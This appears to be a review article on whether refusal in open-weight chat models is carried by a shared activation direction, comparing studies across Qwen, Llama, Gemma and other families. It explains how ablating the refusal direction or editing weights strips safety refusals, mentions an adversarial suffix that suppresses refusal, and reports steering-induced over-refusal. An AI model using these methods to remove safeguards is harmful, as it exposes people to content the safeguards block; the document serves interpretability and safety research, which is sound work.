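# Do Language Models Refuse in the Same Way? Refusal Mechanisms Across Model Families and Sizes

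## What refusal looks like inside a model, and what "universal" can mean

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, a typical chat model apologises briefly and offers other help. In several families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers have traced refusal largely to one direction in the model's internal state. But developers build their models separately, with different data and designs, so a finding about one company's model may not hold for another's. Whether refusal works the same way in all models is an open question, and "the same way" can mean several things.

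### From tokens to refusals

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design that most chat models share, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. The numbers in it at a given layer and token are called activations.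 After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers speak of directions in the residual stream rather than single numbers because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out its individual axes. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing the computation. So when comparing models, the five-hundredth number in one has no natural counterpart in another, even when both have the same design.

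Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, and most refusals come from this step. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, compared checkpoints from before and after post-training. It found that the base versions almost never refused, while the instruction-tuned versions refused reliably but also refused more harmless requests (over-refusal).

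The simplest form of safety training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts paired with target replies and adjusts the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. If some pairs join a harmful prompt to a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that if about 5% of the pairs are of this kind, that is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. For the model Apertus-8B-Instruct, *How I Aligned Your Model* reports 91,642 refusal examples, or 4.2% of the fine-tuning signal, followed by 1,758 preference pairs that teach the model to favour a refusal over a harmful answer. There were few preference pairs because the fine-tuned model already refused most of the prompts, so it gave no harmful answer to pair with a refusal.

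Other developers train in more stages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an NVIDIA model, describes supervised fine-tuning on more than 18 million samples, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then reinforcement learning against a reward model (a second model that scores replies), then another round on checkable tasks. Some of the safety data is in the reward model's training set. Two models can thus refuse the same request after quite different training, which is a reason to look inside them before assuming that they refuse by the same means.

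### Two interventions and what they test

The measurements take a common form in Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, whose thirteen-model result the next section examines. The researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones and record the activations near the end of each prompt, where the model has read the whole request and has yet to reply. Write μ for the average activation on the harmful set and ν for the average on the harmless set. The difference-in-means is

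r = μ − ν

and r̂ is the same vector shrunk to length one. Two interventions then use it. Directional ablation deletes the part of each activation x that lies along r̂:

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is a single number, the amount of x that points along r̂; multiplying it by r̂ turns it back into a vector, which the formula subtracts. Activation addition does the reverse and shifts an activation by the whole difference:

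x' = x + r

A toy model with two numbers per token illustrates both. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two harmless ones produce (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are μ = (4, 5) and ν = (1, 1). Their difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The toy model refuses whenever the score r̂ᵀx exceeds 4.

| Prompt | Activation x | Score r̂ᵀx | x after ablation | Score after adding r |
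|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 6) | 6.6 | (−0.96, 0.72) | 11.6 |
| Harmful | (5, 4) | 6.2 | (1.28, −0.96) | 11.2 |
| Harmless | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) | 5.8 |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 7.0 |

Before any intervention, the toy model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones. Ablation sets every score to zero, so the model answers all four prompts. It leaves the part of each activation perpendicular to r̂ unchanged, so the model keeps any information stored there, such as the topic of the request. Addition raises every score by 5, so the model refuses the harmless prompts as well.

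Ablation tests whether refusal needs the direction, by removing it and checking whether the model stops refusing. Addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, by adding it to a prompt the model would have answered and checking whether the model refuses. A variant of the toy model shows that the two tests can give different results. It has a third coordinate, which is zero at the layer where the researcher took the averages. A later layer sets this coordinate to 3 whenever the prompt contains a word from a fixed list, and the model refuses if the score exceeds 4 *or* the third coordinate exceeds 2. Adding r to a harmless prompt still causes a refusal, so the direction is sufficient. Ablating r from a harmful prompt with a listed word doesn't stop the refusal, because the word still triggers it, so the direction isn't necessary. If the rule used "and" instead of "or", the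 direction would be necessary but not sufficient, because ablation would stop the refusal but addition wouldn't cause one on a harmless prompt without a listed word.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of the "or" case for an idealised network. When several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision, copying in the signal of any one of them flips it, but deleting any single one may not change it. A researcher who ran only the deletions would conclude that each component is dispensable.

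Even when both tests succeed, they support weaker conclusions than they seem to. An ablation result covers only the prompts the researcher tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, notes that another feature might compensate on different prompts, and that an added direction may bypass the computation that would normally have produced it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If activations at a layer merely predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes refusal, the researcher may conclude that intervening there has this effect under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new ways of evading refusal.

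The name "refusal direction" calls for the same caution, because Arditi and colleagues use it as a functional label and allow that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger". The direction may also not be unique. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing capabilities or vague requests. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A direction estimated from one set of prompts may therefore be only one of several that can be used to control refusal in a model.

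### Where the universality hypothesis comes from

The idea that separately trained networks end up alike is older than chat models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained an image classifier four times on the same photographs, each time from a different random starting point. All four networks reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The researchers then paired neurons from different networks by how strongly their activations correlated over the same images. Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts, but the worst-matched ones reached correlations of only about 0.3, which suggests that one network had learned features that another had missed. Groups of neurons in two networks often covered the same small subspace, though the individual neurons divided it up differently. This was an early sign that researchers should compare subspaces before comparing individual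 neurons.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned the observation into a hypothesis in *Zoom In*, an essay that opened a research programme on "circuits", meaning groups of features and the weights that connect them. The last of its three speculative claims, "Universality", is that "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that curve detectors and a few other low-level features recurred in vision networks of different designs. They also warned that different features can be strongly correlated, as a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would be across photographs. In their view, if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features, but if it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance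 to society.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that models share common principles, which each implements somewhat arbitrarily. The paper trained small networks to compose elements of a finite group, for instance to work out which single reshuffling of five objects equals two reshufflings in a row. The networks consistently learned one general algorithm, which can use any of several mathematical encodings of the group. Which encodings a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with the random seed. The paper presents this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, and concludes that studying a single network cannot settle how others behave.

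Results for language models are mixed too. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that specialised attention heads for certain grammatical and numerical tasks appear in models of different sizes after similar amounts of training text, but that two models with different starting points can learn qualitatively different circuits for modular addition. Barez and colleagues find that recurring attention patterns and circuits support weak universality. They find less support for strong universality because the evidence rests mostly on measures of overall similarity that recent studies found fragile. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a middle position based on experiments with small models, in which two training runs learn the same features but the feature directions line up only after a rotation.

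### Four claims under one word

Applied to refusal, "universal" can stand for at least four claims. Each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Every chat model has some refusal direction (the existence claim). Researchers test it by running ablation and addition in each model separately. Difference-in-means returns a vector for any two sets of prompts, so the vector by itself proves nothing; the claim rests on what happens to refusal.

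2. The direction arises at a similar depth and from similar components (the location claim). Since models differ in their number of layers, the comparison has to use relative depth: layer 20 of 40 matches layer 40 of 80. Success at one layer shows that the signal passes through it, which is weaker than showing that it starts there. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run into another, explains why: a late component has already received everything that the earlier layers computed.

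3. The directions correspond under a map between models (the correspondence claim). A researcher feeds both models the same text, fits a map from one activation space to the other, sends the first model's refusal direction through it, and checks whether the result changes refusal in the second. The map must come from data other than the two refusal directions. In any space, some rotation carries any chosen direction onto any other, so a map built to match them would succeed whatever the models were like.

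4. The same chain of computation produces the directions (the shared-computation claim). This concerns the steps between the words of a request and the opening of the apology, and testing it means tracing those steps in both models. It can hold in outline, as weak universality would have it, while the details differ.

The existence claim can be true while correspondence and shared computation are both false. For example, two models, A and B, might each have two numbers per token. On ordinary text, such as novels and news reports, the first number rises in both models when a passage describes someone coming to harm, and the second rises when a passage resembles the wording of typical safety-training prompts. A map between the models fitted on such text therefore matches each number to its counterpart. Because of post-training, however, A carries forward only the harm signal at the end of a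 chat prompt and refuses when the first number exceeds 2, while B carries forward only the wording signal and refuses when the second number exceeds 2.

The researcher now tests both models on a standard set of harmful prompts, all of which describe harm in typical wording. These prompts average (4, 0) in A and (0, 4) in B, and harmless prompts average (0, 0) in both. Each model therefore has a refusal direction that passes both tests: ablating it stops the refusals, and adding it to a harmless prompt causes one. But the map carries A's direction (4, 0) to (4, 0) in B, which is at right angles to B's own direction. Adding it to a harmless prompt in B leaves the second number at zero, so B answers. The two models behave identically on the standard set, but they compute refusal differently, and other prompts reveal the difference. B may refuse a harmless question about how to kill a frozen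 computer program, while A answers it. When a harmful request uses unusual wording, A refuses and B answers.

Two models' refusal directions can also correspond when the models compute refusal differently. Suppose post-training had taught models A and B to write a plain "decline" signal along the same direction, but A did so in response to described harm and B in response to familiar wording. A's direction would then cause refusals in B too, but the two models would still respond differently to the frozen program example.

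## The thirteen-model result and attempts to repeat it

Much of the evidence for the claim that every chat model has some refusal direction comes from a single study. Arditi and colleagues looked for such a direction in thirteen open-weight chat models and found one in each. The models range from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and belong to five families from four developers.

| Family | Developer | Sizes | How the study classes the safety training | Relative depth of the chosen direction |
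|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | Fine-tuning | 53–78% |
| Yi Chat | 01.AI | 6B, 34B | Fine-tuning | about 62% |
| Gemma IT | Google | 2B, 7B | Preference optimisation | 50–56% |
| Llama-2 Chat | Meta | 7B, 13B, 70B | Preference optimisation | 26–65% |
| Llama-3 Instruct | Meta | 8B, 70B | Preference optimisation | 31–38% |

The result held under both kinds of safety training, including preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. But the thirteen models amount to fewer than thirteen independent tests, because models in the same family share a training recipe. If Alibaba's recipe happened to produce a single refusal direction, all four Qwen models would have one.

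### How the study chose one vector per model

A chat template is the fixed text that a developer wraps around each user message, including a few tokens after the request that mark where the reply begins. For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts and computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each of these closing tokens. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five closing tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

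They then used another 32 prompts of each class to choose among the candidate vectors. For each one, they measured how much ablating it lowered refusal on harmful prompts, how much adding it raised refusal on harmless prompts, and how much ablating it changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They kept the vector whose ablation lowered refusal the most, provided that adding it also caused refusals and ablating it left predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction that close to the output may represent little more than the first word of an apology. Deleting it would stop the model from writing that word without showing how the model decides to refuse.

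This procedure picks the best of many vectors using the same two interventions that the study reports, so some success on the validation prompts is guaranteed. The evidence comes from the results on separate test prompts, which the researchers did not use to compute or choose the vector.

### Removing and adding the direction

The harmful test set was JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 requests in ten categories such as fraud, harassment and malware. The researchers scored each reply in two ways. The refusal score shows whether the reply contains any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score shows whether Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labels the reply safe. A reply can be safe without being a refusal. For example, when asked after ablation for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B explained that it is round.

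Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Ablation reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies across the thirteen models. In Llama-3 8B, for example, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that the classifier labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. With 100 prompts, the standard error is at most five percentage points, so these drops are too large to be sampling noise.

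The researchers tested addition on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't give them because yoga might be dangerous.

The strength of this second effect differed widely on the validation prompts. For each model, the study reports the average log-odds of a refusal after addition, estimated from the first word of the reply. Converted to odds, these averages mean that a typical harmless prompt was about 2,000 times as likely to get a refusal as an answer in Llama-3 8B, between 3 and 7 times as likely in the four Qwen models, and 1.1 times as likely in Llama-3 70B. The selection rule partly explains this, because it ranked the vectors by their ablation effect and required only that addition make refusal more likely than not, so another vector might have scored higher on addition. Still, the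 evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal is much stronger for some of the thirteen models than for others.

The depth of the chosen vector also varied, as the table above shows. In Llama-2 70B it came from about a quarter of the way through the model, and in Qwen 72B from more than three-quarters, close to the limit the researchers had set. The vector came from the last token of the template in nine models, the fifth from last in three, and the second from last in one. This variation is only weak evidence against a strict form of the location claim, because several layers may carry nearly the same signal and small differences in score can decide which one is chosen.

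Removing the refusal direction had mostly small side effects. The researchers tested each model with and without its refusal direction on six standard benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Excluding one benchmark, the average loss was below one percentage point, and all but two models stayed within the range expected from noise. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution.

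The remaining benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Scores fell in all thirteen models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions on conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the kinds of questions models refuse, so removing the refusal direction changes how a model answers them.

### System prompts divide Llama-2 from Qwen

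The clearest difference between families appeared in a second test, on the 159 standard requests of HarmBench, another public benchmark. HarmBench has its own classifier for harmful replies, and its rules call for each model's default system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The researchers therefore measured compliance with and without that prompt in the two families for which they had comparable data, using a weight edit that they prove is equivalent to ablation.

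| Model | Compliance when unmodified, default system prompt | Compliance after ablation, default system prompt | Compliance after ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The difference between Llama-2 and Qwen may come from their default system prompts. Llama-2's contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. To test this, Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama-2 prompt to the Qwen models. Compliance after ablation changed little, from 79.2% to 75.5% in Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% in Qwen 14B. They then tried twelve different system prompts on the 7B model of each family. Compliance averaged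 30.0% in Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% in Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9. They conclude that Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general, and they leave the question to further work.

For the existence claim, this means that the direction is necessary for refusal in Llama-2 only under some conditions. The researchers extracted it using templates with no system prompt. Perhaps a safety instruction makes Llama-2 refuse by a second route that doesn't need the direction, like the extra coordinate in the "or" version of the toy model in the previous section. Or perhaps the instruction shifts the refusal signal onto a somewhat different direction, which ablating the original direction misses. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher who tested only without system prompts would have concluded that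 Llama-2 and Qwen were much alike.

Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for untested models, especially larger, proprietary or future ones. They describe their extraction method as a set of heuristics that is probably not optimal, and their paper as an existence proof rather than a study of how best to find the direction. They examined how the direction arises in only one of the thirteen models, Qwen 1.8B. There, the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the user's request. When the researchers appended a string of characters built to defeat refusal, those heads attended to the string instead, and the refusal signal fell to about its level on harmless prompts.

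### Newer generations of the same families

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated the difference-in-means test in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* as a baseline for their own method. They used seven models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama-3 at 8B, and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B. Only Llama-3 8B had been in the earlier study. They also enlarged the training set to 1,184 prompts per class and scored the replies with a different judge.

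The result recurred in all seven models. Compliance on JailbreakBench was between 0.3% and 9.1% before any intervention and between 53.1% and 79.7% after ablation. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, had the lowest compliance after ablation, and Llama-3 8B had the highest. Adding the direction caused all seven models to refuse harmless prompts. The side effects also followed the same pattern. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while scores on the other three benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 points.

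These seven models show that the finding holds in a newer generation, but they add no new developer, since Alibaba, Google and Meta had all supplied models to the first study. In some of the seven, the finding held only narrowly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one of the candidate vectors passed the earlier study's checks for causing refusal and leaving harmless prompts alone. A researcher who sampled fewer layers or tokens could have missed it and concluded that the model had no refusal direction.

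*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, adds evidence from another developer. One of its four models is OLMo-3 7B from Ai2, an American research institute. Ablating one direction in OLMo-3 7B lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero and hardly changed its accuracy at judging right from wrong (73% against 75%). The starting rate was only 25%, so this is a smaller demonstration than the earlier ones.

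### One direction or several

Difference-in-means yields one vector per layer and token, but Wollschläger and colleagues searched the activation space more widely and found many other directions that pass the same two tests. They group these directions into cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative, and ablating any of these sums reduces refusal while adding it causes refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all seven models, although the weakest directions in a cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew.

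A model can have a refusal cone without having several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token, refuses when their sum exceeds 5, and has average activations of (4, 4) on harmful prompts and (0, 0) on harmless ones. The difference-in-means direction is the diagonal. Ablating the first number alone turns (4, 4) into (0, 4), whose sum is 4, so the refusal stops. Adding 5.7 to the first number of a harmless prompt, a shift as long as the difference-in-means vector, brings the sum to 5.7 and causes a refusal. Both interventions also work with the second number and with every non-negative blend of the two. The toy model thus has a two-dimensional cone, although its refusals depend only on the sum. Blends with a negative weight can fail. For example, ablating (1, −1) leaves (4, 4) unchanged because the two are at right angles.

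The researchers therefore looked for stronger evidence of separate mechanisms. They first showed that perpendicular directions can still interact. Ablating one early in a model weakened the other further on, because later layers transform the activations non-linearly. They then required that ablating either direction leave the other's strength in the activations unchanged at nearly every layer. In several models, they found directions that met this condition and changed refusal far more than random vectors did, though each additional direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together had more effect than ablating one.

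This is reasonable evidence for more than one mechanism, at least in the model where the researchers tested the combination. They note that optimising every direction towards the same target replies may have limited how different the directions could become.

### Different kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* keeps the method fixed and varies the reason for refusing, covering eleven categories, from hate speech to incomplete questions, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. As the previous section described, the eleven directions differ, but steering along them has much the same effect. The test set contained equal numbers of prompts that each model had refused and answered, so refusal began at 50%. In 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, adding the direction raised refusal to 90% or more on both harmful and harmless prompts. The exceptions were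 two directions in Llama-3 and one in Qwen. The Qwen direction, which came from incomplete questions, left refusal at 50%.

The ablation results were much less uniform. The table shows how many harmful prompts each model answered after ablation, out of those it had originally refused.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
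| From the most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all eleven categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction worked in all three models, which suggests that the categories share a large common component. Single-category directions usually transferred poorly. In Qwen, the most effective one came from harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, while in the other two models it came from requests for help with crimes.

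The first row is hard to reconcile with the thirteen-model study, which included both Qwen 7B and Llama-3 8B and found that ablating a direction derived from harmful prompts removed most refusals. The difference may lie partly in the test prompts, which included requests that models decline for reasons other than safety. The paper reports elsewhere that ablating the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. But if safety refusals made up around half the pool, as six of the eleven categories suggest, ablating the safety direction should have flipped far more than 1.8% of the prompts in Gemma 2. The small training sets (32 prompts per class) and differences in the chosen layer may also contribute. The study's limitations section makes no claims beyond this class of model, including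 about models of 70B parameters or more.

The same researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, to see what the categories share. They had suitable autoencoders for two models, Gemma 2 and Llama-3. In both, a small core of features recurred across the eleven categories, while a larger number, such as those linked to legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few.

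Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the prompts more tightly. They compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge, such as when a model is asked about a person who doesn't exist. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set on a single topic. The model should refuse two of the prompts in each set, one for each reason, and answer the other two, which are near-identical counterparts of the first two. They tested Llama-3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

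They measured the overlap of the two refusal directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In all six models, the similarity at the layer where it was highest was between 0.70 and 0.79. The paper adds that each direction projects 0.92 to 0.95 of its length onto their shared axis. This follows directly from the similarity, because two unit vectors with similarity *c* each project √((1 + *c*)/2) onto the line midway between them, which is 0.71 even for perpendicular vectors.

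A separate test gives better evidence of a common pattern. In all six models, a probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals, with 80% to 86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. However, the researchers kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended. This excludes cases where the models disagree and may have made them look more alike than they are.

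These similarities are harder to compare with the lower ones in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, typically 0.4 to 0.6 between categories in Gemma 2, because directions can overlap by chance. Reblitz-Richardson measured how activations vary at the template token just before the reply, where the refusal decision can be read. They spread over an effective 8 to 15 dimensions there in OLMo-3, Qwen 2.5, Llama-3.1 and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, compared with more than 30 at ordinary words in the three models with reported figures. Unrelated directions often overlap in a space with so few dimensions. In OLMo-3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama-3.1, the 95th percentile of similarities produced by chance was 0.41 to 0.51. If Gemma 2 is like these models, some of its similarities between categories are no higher than chance would produce, while 0.70 to 0.79 is clearly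 higher.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones in three models, including a Llama model and Gemma 3. For harmful requests, the single best direction captured 73.5% to 79.7% of the variation among the refusal directions of different tasks. It captured less for mistaken refusals in all three models, by 32.8 percentage points in the Llama model but only 4.3 and 6.2 in the others. The paper therefore treats its result for harmful requests as close to model-invariant and its result for mistaken refusals as established only on Llama. Both results are geometric measures of how well one direction summarises the refusals, and they don't show what happens when that direction is removed.

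### Models that fit the pattern only partly

Ablating one direction was less effective at suppressing refusal in several models. The project page *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an informal study of seven models with fewer than 10B parameters each, reports the highest compliance achieved by ablating any single vector.

| Model | Highest compliance after ablating one direction |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | about 96% |
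| Qwen 1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | about 80% |
| Phi-3 mini (Microsoft) | about 39% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | about 21% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | about 15% |

Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B behaved the same way in this later study as they had in the thirteen-model study. The Llama models differed from one another, even though the same company made them. Its author infers that refusal lies along one direction in some models and several in others, and suggests that training choices or scale may be the cause. The section on model size discusses scale further.

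The low figures are less certain than the high ones because a working vector shows that a direction exists, while a failed search may have missed it. The search in Qwen 2.5 7B found only one usable candidate, which suggests that such a miss is possible. The evidence reviewed here includes no comparable independent test of Phi-3 or Llama-3.2.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, also fit the pattern less well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applied the same extraction and ablation to several of them and concluded that one direction separates refusal from general capabilities less cleanly than in ordinary chat models, so removing refusal this way damages more of a reasoning model's other abilities.

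Models that have a usable refusal direction may still differ in what activates it. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations from one request into a closely matched one and measured how much of the refusal decision moved with them. In OLMo-3, refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm and not to most of what the model represents about right and wrong. In Llama-3.1, it responded to moral content more broadly. The Qwen 2.5 sample was too small to tell. In GPT-OSS, refusal responded to harm, but the model's written reasoning could also cause or prevent a refusal. Only the OLMo-3 result rests on the full causal test, with 42 pairs of requests, and the preprint describes the comparison across the four models as a consistency check. If the difference between OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 holds up, it is a real example of what models A and B illustrated in the previous section, where both models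 have a refusal direction but compute it from different information.

### Findings that recurred and findings that did not

| Finding | Did it recur? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one direction sharply reduces refusal | Mostly | All 13 models in Arditi and colleagues, all 7 in Wollschläger and colleagues, and OLMo-3 7B; much weaker in Phi-3 mini and two Llama-3.2 models |
| Adding the direction causes refusals of harmless prompts | Yes, with varying strength | The same 13 and 7 models; odds of refusal from about 1 to 1 up to about 2,000 to 1 |
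| TruthfulQA scores fall after ablation while other benchmarks change little | Yes | The same 13 and 7 models, with larger losses elsewhere in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B |
| Several different directions can control refusal | Yes | Cones in 7 models; category directions in 3 |
| Refusals for different reasons share a common component | Yes | 3 models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*; 3 models and their retrained versions in Son and colleagues |
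| Activations occupy few dimensions just before the reply | Yes | 4 models in Reblitz-Richardson |
| The chosen direction lies at a similar relative depth | No | From 26% in Llama-2 70B to 78% in Qwen 72B |
| A system prompt preserves refusal after ablation | No | Strong effect in Llama-2, almost none in Qwen |
| One direction summarises refusals of harmful requests much better than mistaken refusals | No | Clear only in the Llama model of *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* |
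| Ablation leaves general capabilities nearly intact | Not in reasoning models | *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* |
| Refusal responds to the same information | Apparently not | Harm in OLMo-3, broader moral content in Llama-3.1, unresolved in Qwen 2.5 |

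## How comparisons between models can mislead

Researchers comparing refusal across models must choose what counts as one test, which of many candidate vectors to keep, which prompts to use, and how to label the replies. Any of these choices can make two models look more alike, or more different, than they are.

### Related models are not independent tests

If a share *p* of all chat models have a working refusal direction, the chance of finding one in every one of *n* randomly chosen models is *p*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 0.05^(1/*n*). For thirteen successes in thirteen models, the bound is about 79%, so this result is compatible with one chat model in five having no such direction.

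The bound falls quickly if the researcher counts families or developers instead of models.

| What counts as one test | Record | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| A model in the thirteen-model study | 13 of 13 | 79% |
| A model, after adding the seven that Wollschläger and colleagues tested (one is in both sets) | 19 of 19 | 85% |
| A family in the thirteen-model study | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| A developer, in either study | 4 of 4 | 47% |

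The second study raises the bound for models but not the bound for developers. The best figure probably lies between the two. If results for models in the same family have correlation ρ, and families have *m* members on average, then *n* models carry roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirteen models in five families with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about seven independent models, which gives a bound of 66%. The correlation is probably below 1, since Llama models of different generations responded quite differently to ablation in *Refusal Structure Across Models*.

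All these figures assume a random sample, which none of the studies had. Arditi and colleagues describe their thirteen models as popular and open-source. Researchers study such models because they can download them and because other researchers use them. A closed model, or one from a small developer with unusual safety training, could not have been selected, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Testing additional popular open models doesn't fix this, so it helps more to choose models that differ in the factor under study, such as developer or training method, and to state which population the result is meant to cover.

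Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing few models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares five pairs of older and newer releases, scoring every model on the same 972 harmful prompts. After edits based on a refusal direction, the newer release retained between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one, depending on the pair. Young points out that a researcher who tested only the OLMo pair would have concluded that newer models resist such edits, while one who tested only the Mistral Small pair would have concluded the opposite. The large prompt set makes each pair's figure more precise, but there are still only five pairs to generalise from.

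### Picking the best of many vectors

When a researcher keeps the best of many candidate vectors, as in the thirteen-model study, some candidates will look good by luck. Llama-3 8B has 160 candidates, from 32 layers and five closing tokens. If none had any real effect, and each had a 5% chance of seeming effective on the validation prompts, about eight would seem effective. An 80-layer model with the same five closing tokens would have 400 candidates, and about twenty would seem effective. Neighbouring layers carry similar signals, so there are fewer independent chances than candidates, but deeper models still get more of them. This matters little when ablating the chosen vector nearly eliminates refusal on fresh prompts, but more when two models differ by only a few points.

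The method that scores best on one set of prompts may not be the best on another. Young's study chose among several editing methods by their scores on 100 development prompts. The top method on those prompts was also the best on the held-out prompts in only 7 of 12 cases.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026), a study of refusals that depend on how a user phrases a request, uses a stricter procedure. It chose a layer on two development sets and confirmed the choice on a third. It fixed the direction before the main test, which included none of the development material. It also ran the intervention at every layer, but used those results only to describe the chosen layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) avoids the search by taking directions at three depths, set in advance as fractions of the model's layers. This treats every model alike, but it could miss the effective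 layer in some of them, since the best depth varied widely in the thirteen-model study.

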